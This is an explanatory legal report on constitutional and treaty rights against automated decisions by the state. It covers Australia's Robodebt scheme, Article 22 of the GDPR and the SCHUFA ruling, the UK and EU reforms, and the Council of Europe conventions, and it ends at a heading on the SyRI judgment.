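# Constitutional rights against automated decisions by the state

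## How states automate decisions and which rights are proposed in response

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes or largely determines. Public authorities use such decisions for welfare benefits, visas, tax penalties and bail, and began doing so long before the current interest in artificial intelligence. As the legal scholar Langford notes in *Taming the Digital Leviathan*, Norway was calculating housing benefits fully automatically in 1972.

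Four rights recur in proposals for controlling automated decisions by the state. A right to a human decision requires that a person make the decision or be able to remake it. A right to reasons entitles people to an explanation of the decision that they can understand and use. A right to be heard entitles them to present facts and arguments before an adverse decision takes effect, and a right to contest entitles them to have it re-examined and corrected afterwards. Reasons, hearings and appeals are older than computers, because citizens also needed protection from careless or hostile officials. The claim to a human decision-maker is new because all decision-makers used to be human.

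### Three kinds of decision software

Rule-based software applies conditions that a programmer wrote in advance. If a statute pays a benefit to people below a certain income, the code compares the income with the threshold, and anyone with access to the code can trace the result step by step. A typical failure is a mismatch between the code and the law, as happened with Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework. The system suspends or cancels the payments of job seekers who miss obligations such as interviews and job applications. In 2022 a new statute required officials to consider each person's circumstances before cancelling payments, but nobody adapted the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, found that payments still stopped as soon as an officer recorded a failure, as ACS reported in *Not lawful govt system cancelled 1 009 job seekers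 benefits*. Michael West Media's *Shadows of robodebt as welfare unlawfully cancelled* (2025) gives a slightly lower count than ACS, 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The government resumed cancellations in October 2026 after a pause of more than two years, despite objections from welfare groups, according to The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026).

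Predictive software relies on patterns that an algorithm finds in the records of past cases, rather than on rules written by legislators or programmers. The resulting statistical model turns a new person's data into a forecast, such as a probability of reoffending. Because the forecast is based on what happened to people with similar records, it will be wrong about some individuals even when it is right on average. Britain currently uses such software to profile prisoners. A parliamentary inquiry heard that this profiling disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Langford reports that New Zealand uses a prediction model to help handle claims under its national accident compensation scheme.

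A language model is a general-purpose system trained on very large amounts of text. An office can give it a case file, including the application form, letters and medical reports, and get back a summary or a draft decision with reasons. Governments have been more willing to use models for summaries. In 2025 the UK Home Office published an evaluation of trials in which a language model summarized the transcripts of asylum interviews for caseworkers, who then decided the claims themselves. Clear public examples of a model drafting the decision are harder to find. But a summary can also influence the decision, because an official who reads only the summary relies on facts that the model selected.

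### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best introduction to the four rights, although it used none of the newer technology. From about July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services, which paid social security through the agency Centrelink, searched tax records for people it might have overpaid. Australian benefits depend on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings fortnightly, but the scheme relied on the tax office's figure for the whole year.

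The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how the department used income averaging. Software spread a person's employment income for the year evenly over the fortnights of that year. It then compared the average with the amount the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. Where the average was higher, the department inferred under-reporting and invited the person to disprove it. Anyone who failed to do so received a demand for repayment.

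A person might earn A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the year, lose the job, live on benefits with no earnings for the next 13, and report everything correctly.

| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| On benefit | No | Yes |
| Apparent under-reporting per fortnight | – | A$1,000 |

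Averaging thus creates A$13,000 of income that the person did not have while on benefit. The size of the resulting debt depends on the income test. Suppose, for simplicity, that each dollar earned above A$100 in a fortnight reduces the benefit by 50 cents. An income of A$1,000 would then reduce it by A$450, so over 13 fortnights the person would appear to owe A$5,850 when they actually owe nothing.

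The mistake does not cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates the person's earnings in the half of the year they worked, but they received no benefit in those months, so no underpayment offsets the false debt. The method gives the right answer for someone who actually earned A$1,000 every fortnight, but the annual total is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish them. The method therefore failed people with casual, seasonal or interrupted work, who are common among benefit recipients. It also suited students poorly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide, as an expert witness to the later public inquiry explained on the website Austaxpolicy.

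According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Australian government unlawfully asserted debts of at least A$1.763 billion against approximately 433,000 people, an average of about A$4,070 each, and recovered some A$751 million from about 381,000 of them. It deducted money from later benefits, seized tax refunds and took money from bank accounts. Katherine Prygodicz, after whom the case is named, twice faced demands over a debt of more than A$14,000, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

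In 2022 the government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, and it reported in July 2023. It found that averaging did not follow the Social Security Act's method of calculation, that the results were frequently inaccurate, and that the demands made recipients and their families suffer. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted its description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Much of the inquiry concerned what officials knew. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation, yet the proposal that went to Cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing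 the Cabinet proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017, the year the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law.

The government withdrew the debts, promised to refund what it had collected, and in 2021 settled a class action for a further A$112 million. Documents from the royal commission then supported a new allegation that officials had known of the illegality or been recklessly indifferent to it. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. Most can choose between an individual assessment of their losses and a fixed payment, which is A$1,750 if the government collected money they did not owe and A$1,000 for others who can show that the demand caused them loss. The fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027 and the individually assessed ones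 start in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The withdrawn debts and the two settlements bring the total cost to about A$2.4 billion. The government had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

### What the four rights would have done

Given proper reasons, the worker with the false debt of A$5,850 would have learned that the department had divided a yearly total by 26 and had no record of any earnings in the fortnights at issue. A person who had been out of work for half the year would probably have spotted the error at once. According to Beach, the letters referred to a difference between the tax office's income information and Centrelink's and asked the recipient to confirm or update it. This was enough to alarm recipients but didn't show them what had gone wrong.

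Robodebt included a form of hearing, since recipients could send in evidence before the department decided on a debt. But they had no real case to answer, because the department had no evidence about any particular fortnight and treated a failure to reply as proof. Some recipients had to account for earnings as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. A right to be heard would have helped recipients if it had obliged the department to produce some evidence first and to wait for their reply before collecting. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people have ample opportunity to challenge a proposed debt before recovery starts and that, so far as the law allows, the department not recover a debt while it is in dispute.

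A human official who looked at the file might have noticed that the yearly total fitted a job that ended halfway through, but an official under orders to apply the average would also have arrived at A$5,850, only more slowly. Lawyers therefore speak of meaningful human involvement, meaning participation by a person with the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. European safeguards usually apply to solely automated decisions, in which no human plays a meaningful part. The leading example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. An official's presence can make little difference. Under the Targeted Compliance Framework, officers recorded the failures that triggered the cancellations but did not go on to consider whether cancellation was justified.

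People had a right to contest their debts, and some succeeded. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which then reviewed federal decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases, but the government kept using it against everyone else. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judge who approved the first settlement described many recipients as marginalised or vulnerable and ill-equipped to challenge the debts. The worker might therefore have won an appeal while a neighbour with an identical false debt paid. Unless the authority has to correct its method as well as the individual case, a right to contest does not protect people who do not appeal. One relevant recommendation of the Royal Commission was to publish first-instance social security decisions that involve significant points of law.

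For automation in general, the Royal Commission recommended a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of automated processes, and access to business rules and algorithms so that independent experts can examine them. It also proposed a body to audit such systems. The Commission made 57 recommendations but did not call for a human decision-maker in every case, even though the scheme it investigated had become a well-known example of automated government.

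Robodebt's software did little more than divide and subtract. A clerk could have done the same sums by hand, though not at the rate of 20,000 notices a week that the scheme had reached by the end of 2016. The harm came from the speed and volume of the notices and from the decision to make recipients disprove an inference. A law that protected people only against machine learning or language models would not have helped Robodebt's victims.

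### Statutes, treaties and constitutional guarantees

How much protection any of these rights gives depends on the kind of law that contains it. A statute binds officials, but the legislature can amend or repeal it. Robodebt was unlawful because it departed from the Social Security Act, and a separate department, the Department of Social Services, had advised before the scheme began that it would need legislative change. Had Parliament amended the Act to allow averaging, the worker's false debt might have become lawful. EU legislation such as the GDPR prevails over conflicting national law, but the EU's legislature can still change it. A treaty binds a state that has ratified it towards other states, but whether a citizen can rely on it in a domestic court varies from country to country. Langford points out that the United States signed but never ratified the international covenant that recognises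 a right to social security. A constitutional guarantee, whether written in a constitution or derived from one by courts, binds the legislature too. Courts with the power of constitutional review can refuse to apply a statute that violates it. American due process, the rule that the state may not take life, liberty or property without fair procedure, has this force.

Robodebt makes the case for the four rights look easier than it is, because its method was so plainly wrong. Langford warns against judging automation by its scandals. He argues that human decision-making is also a black box, prone to bias, laziness and error, and that the aim should be to minimise danger from both machines and people. Some faults are also easier to repair in software. Auditors reported errors in Ontario's benefits system in 2015, and Langford found it difficult to trace those errors in their later reports. If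 a government had software that calculated benefits closer to what the statute prescribes than its officials do, or forecast more reliably who will fail to appear in court, a hearing or a human review would catch fewer mistakes than before. It could also introduce new ones whenever an official overrode a correct result. If the four rights exist only to prevent errors, their justification shrinks as the software improves. If any of them also protects something else, such as a person's standing to demand an answer from the state, its justification may not shrink.

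## When Article 22 of the GDPR applies to a decision by the state

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that seriously affect a person, whether a company or a public authority makes them. The state has a wide exception, because a legislature can authorise such decisions if it also provides safeguards.

### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The rule originated in the French data protection law of January 1978, which prohibited courts from basing any assessment of a person's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Administrative authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision. The law also entitled people to know and dispute the information and reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them.

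Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive extended the rule for authorities and companies to the whole EU. It covered decisions with legal or other significant effects that were based solely on an automated evaluation of personal aspects, such as creditworthiness, reliability or performance at work. During negotiations in 1992, the European Commission explained that the results of sophisticated software look objective, so a human decision-maker may give them too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Psychologists now call this automation bias. But Article 15 applied only where no human took part in the decision, so it did little about officials who defer to software.

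The GDPR replaced the directive in May 2018. In Article 22, profiling (the automated evaluation of personal aspects) is only one example of automated processing, so on the usual reading the article also covers simple rule-based software. Robodebt's income averaging did not evaluate anyone's character or performance, so it would arguably have fallen outside Article 15 of the directive but within Article 22.

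### What counts as a solely automated decision

Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision". Tax assessments and refusals of housing benefit are clearly decisions, but preparatory steps are harder to classify. For example, software that ranks benefit claims by suspected fraud does not decide the claims.

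The main guidance on the word "solely" comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the body through which Europe's data protection authorities cooperated before 2018. Under its guidelines on automated decisions, a decision is still solely automated if an official routinely applies the software's result without any real influence on it. For human review to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the result and must consider all the relevant data.

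A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Working Party's examples include the denial of child benefit, refusal of entry at a border and denial of citizenship, so most of the state decisions in this report meet this condition. Selection for a fraud investigation is a borderline case. It does not itself change what the person is entitled to, but if the authority suspends payments during the investigation, the person may fall behind on rent before the authority reaches a finding.

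Article 22 allows a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it. Public authorities seldom decide about people under a contract. Consent is also a weak basis for them, since someone who needs a benefit or a visa can hardly refuse, and the GDPR's preamble warns against relying on consent where there is such an imbalance of power. States therefore mostly rely on authorisation by law. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as the health records that matter in many disability claims. An authority may base a solely automated decision on such data only with explicit consent or for a substantial public interest laid down in law, and it must add suitable safeguards.

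### How legislatures authorise automated decisions

The best-known safeguards are in paragraph 3 of Article 22, which gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. But the paragraph applies only to decisions based on contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, that law must itself provide "suitable measures" to protect the person. Article 22 does not list these measures, and national legislatures have chosen different ones.

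Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017 allows authorities to make decisions automatically. The safeguards are the general rules on giving reasons, correction and appeal, which apply equally to decisions by officials.

Germany's general rule, from 2017, allows a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and the authority has no discretion or room for judgement. Tax offices may issue assessments automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. Taxpayers can have an official handle theirs by entering an explanation in a designated field of the tax return. Social security authorities must consider relevant facts supplied by a claimant that the automated procedure would otherwise miss.

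Finland's 2023 legislation goes further and lets authorities automate only cases that need no individual judgement. They must use rules that people have drawn up in advance, and must normally offer a free reconsideration by an official. In France, an authority must be able to explain in detail and in intelligible form how the algorithm worked in the person's case, and it may not decide an administrative appeal by software alone.

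Article 22's safeguards do not guarantee accuracy. Suppose a European legislature authorised automated debt notices and gave recipients a right to human review. The scheme could comply with Article 22 even if it calculated the debts by income averaging. Anyone challenging it would have to rely on other rules, such as the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate or the social security statute itself.

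### SCHUFA and risk scores

Many authorities use software to give an official a risk score, and the official makes the final decision. The leading case on scores, *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, C-634/21, concerned a private company. The Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretations of EU law bind national courts, decided it in December 2023.

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that supplies lenders with scores estimating how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to an applicant known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA for information about the data it held and asked it to erase data that was allegedly wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its general method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had supported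 this argument in 2014, when it held under the older law that a score was not an automated decision if a person made the final one. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. OQ then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice.

The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender made a decision, a human employee there could keep the whole process outside Article 22. SCHUFA, which alone knew how the score had come about, would then owe the applicant none of the information that the GDPR attaches to automated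 decisions. (In a 2025 judgment, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Court set out what that information must include.)

In this judgment, the Court also settled an old dispute by holding that Article 22 is a prohibition rather than a right that a person has to invoke. An authority that breaches it therefore acts unlawfully even towards people who do not know about the GDPR and do not object, which matters when a scheme affects hundreds of thousands of people.

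In a less noticed passage that may matter more to legislatures, the Court relied on the preamble to state that the suitable measures in an authorising law include at least human intervention and the opportunity to express a point of view and contest the decision. The wording of paragraph 3 does not require this. The Court was discussing a German provision on credit scoring, not a welfare or tax statute, so it remains open whether a law like Sweden's, which relies on general administrative procedure, provides enough safeguards.

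The Court's reasoning extends naturally to the public sector. If a welfare office almost always stops payments when a fraud score is high, the score itself may count as the decision, even though an official signs the letter. The authority or contractor that produces the score would then need a legal basis under Article 22. But proving that officials draw strongly on a score is difficult. If they reject 970 of 1,000 claims flagged by software, they may have followed the flags blindly, or they may have examined every file carefully and found that the software was usually right. The agreement rate is 97% either way. More accurate software makes the problem worse, since even a conscientious reviewer will rarely disagree with it. Better evidence would be how long officials spend on each file, what information they see and whether they catch flags known to be wrong.

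Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied *SCHUFA* to a public body two weeks after the judgment. The Austrian employment service had developed a statistical model that sorted job seekers into groups with high, medium and low prospects, to guide how much support each received. People were placed in the low group if the model estimated their chance of six months' employment in the following two years at less than 25%. The data protection authority had prohibited the system in 2020, and a lower court had lifted the prohibition because counsellors made the final decision. The Supreme Administrative Court set that ruling aside. The counsellors' formal power to change a job seeker's group was not enough to rule out Article 22, and the lower court had to establish how far the model's result determined what counsellors did in practice.

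### Police and criminal courts

The GDPR does not apply when authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime or to carry out criminal penalties. The Law Enforcement Directive, adopted together with the GDPR in 2016, governs that processing. A risk score in a decision on pre-trial detention would therefore fall under Article 11 of the directive rather than Article 22 of the GDPR.

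Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and provides appropriate safeguards. It makes no exception for contract or consent. The law must guarantee at least a right to human intervention, but the article itself does not mention a right to contest the decision. Article 11 also prohibits profiling that results in discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. Because it is part of a directive, it generally works through national legislation, whereas people can rely on Article 22 directly.

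The Court of Justice was stricter about the related rules for screening air passengers. Under a separate directive, airlines send booking data to national police units, which compare it automatically with databases and with criteria meant to identify terrorists and serious criminals. In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), the Court noted that at least five out of six automated matches in 2018 and 2019 had proved wrong on human review. It required a person to review each match individually before the authorities act on it. It also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention.

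### The British reform

After leaving the EU, the United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026.

Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement, and requires organisations to consider how far they reached the decision by profiling. Article 22B still prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated and use sensitive data, with some exceptions. Other significant automated decisions no longer need a special justification. A tax authority that does not use sensitive data can therefore automate a penalty on the same legal basis as the rest of its work, without a statute that specifically authorises automation.

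In return, Article 22C applies the same safeguards to all significant automated decisions. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. For decisions authorised by law, the earlier British rules gave people one month to ask for the decision to be reconsidered or for a human to make a new one. Article 22D allows ministers, with parliamentary approval, to specify what counts as meaningful human involvement or a significant effect.

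| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | UK Articles 22A–22D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bodies covered | EU authorities outside criminal law enforcement | Police, prosecutors and criminal courts in the EU | UK authorities outside criminal law enforcement |
| When software alone may decide | In practice, when a law authorises it | When a law authorises it | Generally, unless the decision uses sensitive data |
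| Minimum safeguards | Those in the authorising law; after *SCHUFA*, at least human intervention, a chance to comment and a chance to contest | Human intervention | Information, representations, human intervention and a chance to contest |

Supporters of the British approach can argue that it directs protection to where people need it. Authorities could escape the old version of Article 22 by adding a reviewer who changed nothing. They now have less reason to hide the automation and must offer every affected person a remedy. But nearly all the safeguards depend on the person taking action after the decision, which many Robodebt recipients were poorly placed to do. For much of the administration, the reform also removes the requirement of specific authorisation, which forces a government to defend an automated scheme in the legislature before it starts.

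### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission proposed a milder change in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a bill that amends several EU digital laws. The bill's declared aim is to clarify the GDPR while keeping its core intact, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

The Commission wanted to reword the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision so that it allowed organisations to make such decisions, but only under the three existing exceptions. It also wanted to relax the exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract. On a strict reading, automation is never necessary, because a bank could always pay someone to assess loan applications by hand. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could make the decision would no longer prevent an organisation from using the exception. The Commission said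 this would provide greater legal certainty, according to the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). An organisation choosing between equally effective automated methods would still have to use the less intrusive one.

The case for loosening is strongest here. An exception that never applies serves no purpose, and a customer who wants an answer at midnight gains little from waiting for an employee to confirm a routine approval. Under the safeguards in paragraph 3, a rejected applicant could still demand human intervention.

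EDRi, a network of European digital rights organisations, opposes the change. *Beyond Simplification*, its paper on the subject, argues that the change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. EDRi expects automated decisions to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. It also argues that such a choice does not belong in a simplification bill and requires a full legislative proposal and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights.

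The new wording alone would change less than EDRi suggests, since "only if" and "not unless" allow the same decisions when the conditions are the same. It could still influence the courts, which tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. The relaxed necessity test would change more, because it would let companies automate decisions that they currently cannot justify under the contract exception. Public authorities would see little change, because they seldom rely on contracts, apart from bodies such as municipal landlords and state-owned banks, and the proposal would not change the exception for decisions authorised by law.

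The Council of the EU, which represents the national governments, has changed its position on Article 22. Its first compromise text, in February 2026, dropped the Commission's amendment. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this and urged the governments not to reopen the matter, but they reopened it within weeks. Several governments had asked for a compromise, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note of 17 April. The revised text restored the prohibition and kept the wording of the three exceptions, but put the looser reading of "necessary" into recital 38 of the preamble. The looser reading has less force there than it would in the article itself, because a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. The Council's draft negotiating mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and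 of the Council* (2026), contains the same clarification.

The governments were due to approve the mandate at the end of June, but Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by the Czech technology association AAVIT. The governments reached agreement on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the deal's main points are personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. If the mandate kept the June wording on Article 22, the governments will defend the existing prohibition with a more generous reading of the contract exception.

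The European Parliament has not yet adopted its position. A joint draft report by its civil liberties and industry committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The privacy organisation noyb has since analysed more than 1,000 proposed amendments on data protection and electronic privacy for its *Ranking* of members of Parliament. National leaders had called for agreement on the package by the end of 2026, but Rudl reports that Parliament's position is not due until February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start after that, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

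## What the Council of Europe conventions require

The Council of Europe is separate from the European Union, and its 46 member states include every EU country as well as the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Turkey and Ukraine. Three of its treaties are relevant to automated decisions by the state. The European Convention on Human Rights of 1950 is in force and has its own court, but its text does not mention automation. Convention 108+ (the data protection convention as modernised by a 2018 protocol) and the Framework Convention on AI of 2024 contain more specific rules, but neither is in force because too few states have ratified them.

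### Convention 108+

The original Convention 108 (1981) has no rule on automated decisions, although its title refers to "automatic processing". The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) adds one in a new Article 9, which gives everyone the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them "without having his or her views taken into consideration".

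The right is weaker than the prohibition in Article 22 of the GDPR because software may make the decision as long as the authority takes account of what the person has to say. This makes the rule closer to a right to be heard than to a right to a human decision. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2018) on the protocol mentions the refusal of a social benefit as a typical case. People should be able to show that their data may be inaccurate before the authority uses it, or that a profile does not fit their situation. The worker in the Robodebt example could have told the department before it calculated any debt that the job had ended halfway through the year.

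The wording does not specify who has to consider these views. According to the explanatory report, people will usually address them to the controller, the organisation responsible for the processing. In 2018 this meant, in practice, that an official considered them. A language model can now read a letter of objection and revise the result, and Article 9 does not expressly rule this out. A court might still do so, because under the explanatory report people must be able to put their arguments "in a meaningful manner".

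The right to have one's views considered does not apply if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. A legislature can therefore permit full automation, as it can under the GDPR, and the treaty does not list the measures it must adopt. The other rights in Article 9 still apply to these decisions.

One right is to know, on request, the reasoning behind data processing whose results an authority applies to the person. This right applies even if the decision was not solely automated, so a person can ask how a risk score was produced when an official used it as one factor among several. The Council of Europe gives the example of credit scoring, where applicants should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no" and not only the outcome. The explanatory report does not specify how detailed the account must be.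 A lenient court might accept a list of the factors in a model, although the list would not tell an applicant which factor decided the outcome.

People also have the right to object to the data processing itself, on grounds relating to their own situation. Someone who has fled a violent partner might object to a data match that would put their new address into a widely shared file. The authority must then stop unless it demonstrates legitimate grounds that override the person's interests. This puts the burden of proof on the authority, but a tax or welfare office can often meet it by pointing to its statutory duties. An objection also does not correct a wrong decision, so people have to rely on the rights to rectification and to a remedy for that.

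Article 11 allows states to restrict any of the rights in Article 9 for purposes such as national security, criminal investigation and the state's important economic and financial interests, which include tax collection. The restriction must be provided for by law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate in a democratic society. A government could use this article to keep parts of a fraud model secret, but it would have to show that secrecy met a pressing social need and that no less intrusive measure would be enough.

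The protocol originally needed the consent of every party to the 1981 convention. Since October 2023, five years after it opened for signature, 38 ratifications have been enough. Moldova's ratification on 15 May 2026 was the 34th (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026), and no other state had followed by late November. Seven EU countries have signed but not ratified, according to Overheid.nl's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Any four of them could bring the protocol into force. Their residents would gain little, since the GDPR already protects them, but people in countries that have already ratified, such as Armenia, Argentina and Serbia, would gain a treaty guarantee. Under the modernised convention, a state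 should already have its domestic legislation in force when it ratifies.

### The Framework Convention on AI

The Framework Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) opened for signature in Vilnius in September 2024, after negotiations that included the EU, the United States, Japan and Australia. Its text is looser than that of Convention 108+, and its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) states that no provision is intended to create new human rights. The aim is to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI.

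Article 3 requires each state to apply the treaty to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so a government cannot escape it by hiring a contractor to score benefit claims. For other private actors, states can either apply the treaty's principles and obligations directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, connects this treatment of public and private actors with the setting in which governments negotiated the treaty. Norway has chosen direct application, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine has opted for other measures, according to the declarations in Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

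The treaty does not cover national defence. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. A border agency might invoke this exemption for software that screens visa applicants for links to terrorism, but it would have more difficulty invoking it for software that estimates whether a tourist will overstay.

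Another limit is the Framework Convention's definition of an AI system, which covers software that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Council of Europe contrasts this with simpler software that follows rules defined solely by people, so Robodebt's income averaging would probably fall outside the convention. Convention 108+ would cover it, because that treaty applies to any processing of personal data by computer.

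#### Decisions "substantially informed" by AI

Article 14 covers remedies for human rights violations that result from the use of AI. States must ensure that authorities document systems which could significantly affect human rights and give the information to the bodies authorised to see it and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by the use of the system" and, where relevant, the use of the system itself. They must also have an effective way to complain to a competent authority.

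The phrase "substantially informed" covers more decisions than "solely automated". Suppose an official receives a high fraud score, reads the claimant's file, telephones the claimant and then stops the benefit, giving the score considerable weight. Because the human involvement was meaningful, Article 22 of the GDPR and the right to have one's views considered in Convention 108+ would not normally apply, but Article 14 would. The same is true when an official refuses an asylum claim after reading a language model's summary of the interview.

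Under Article 14, claimants do not have to show that the human contribution was nominal, so they avoid the problem of proof they face after *SCHUFA*. Parties will still dispute the threshold, because the treaty does not define "substantially" and an authority can argue that its officials only glanced at the score.

Article 14 gives people less than the narrower rules do. It entitles them to information and a way to complain, but not to human review of the decision. States must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required" by their international obligations, and in a way that fits their domestic legal systems.

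Article 15 requires effective procedural guarantees where an AI system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. It leaves the content of those guarantees to the applicable international and domestic law. A country whose law already grants hearings and appeals must keep them available when AI is involved, but the article does not specify what a country with weak procedures must add. States must also seek to ensure, as appropriate, that people know when they are interacting with an AI system rather than a human. This would help someone using a welfare office's chatbot, but not a claimant whose file a model scores in the background, because that claimant does not interact with the system.

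#### Enforcement and status

Neither of the newer treaties has a court or lets individuals complain to an international body. Under Convention 108+, a committee of the parties reviews each state's compliance and can recommend changes by a four-fifths majority, in a vote that excludes the state concerned. Individuals have to go to their national data protection authority and courts. The Framework Convention requires states to report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes between states.

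States also have wide discretion in how they comply with the Framework Convention. Most obligations are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing law may be enough, and under the explanatory report, guidance, circulars and other non-binding measures can also count. This flexibility allows countries with very different legal systems to join, but a claimant relying on the treaty in a national court would struggle to name a specific duty that the government had breached.

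The Framework Convention enters into force about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and Albania became the 21st signatory a month later. Bosnia and Herzegovina ratified on 28 October, according to the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026). The Council of Europe had listed no further ratifications when it last updated its November record. At that point, the convention still needed three more, at least two of them from member states, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

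No EU country has signed the treaty separately. Under EU law, an agreement the EU concludes also binds its member states, so they have little reason to ratify on their own. The ratifications by Council of Europe member states will probably have to come from the other signatories, such as Norway, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

The European Convention on Human Rights already binds all 46 member states. People who have exhausted the remedies in their own country can apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, whose judgments bind the state concerned. Three articles are relevant to automated decisions.

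Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal when a dispute concerns a person's civil rights and obligations or a criminal charge. The Strasbourg court has extended it to disputes over social insurance and, since *Salesi v. Italy* (1993), over welfare assistance. It also covers tax penalties, which the court treats as criminal for this purpose (*Jussila v. Finland*, 2006). It does not cover ordinary tax assessments or decisions on the entry and stay of foreigners.

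Article 6 does not prevent software from making the initial decision. An administrative decision need not meet its standards if the person can then go to a court that can examine the relevant questions of fact and law. If the authority refuses to disclose how a statistical model produced a score, and the judges simply accept the score, the court has not genuinely examined the claimant's case.

Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. A public authority that combines a person's tax, benefit and housing records interferes with that person's private life. The interference must have a basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as the economic well-being of the country, and be necessary in a democratic society. The last condition requires a fair balance between the public interest and the individual's interests.

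Article 13 guarantees an effective remedy before a national authority to anyone with an arguable claim that the state has violated a Convention right. The authority need not be a court. Article 13 can help where Article 6 does not apply, for instance if an automated visa refusal separates a family and so affects rights under Article 8. But it does not guarantee a way to challenge a statute as such, which is a serious gap when the legislature has authorised the automated scheme.

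#### The SyRI judgment

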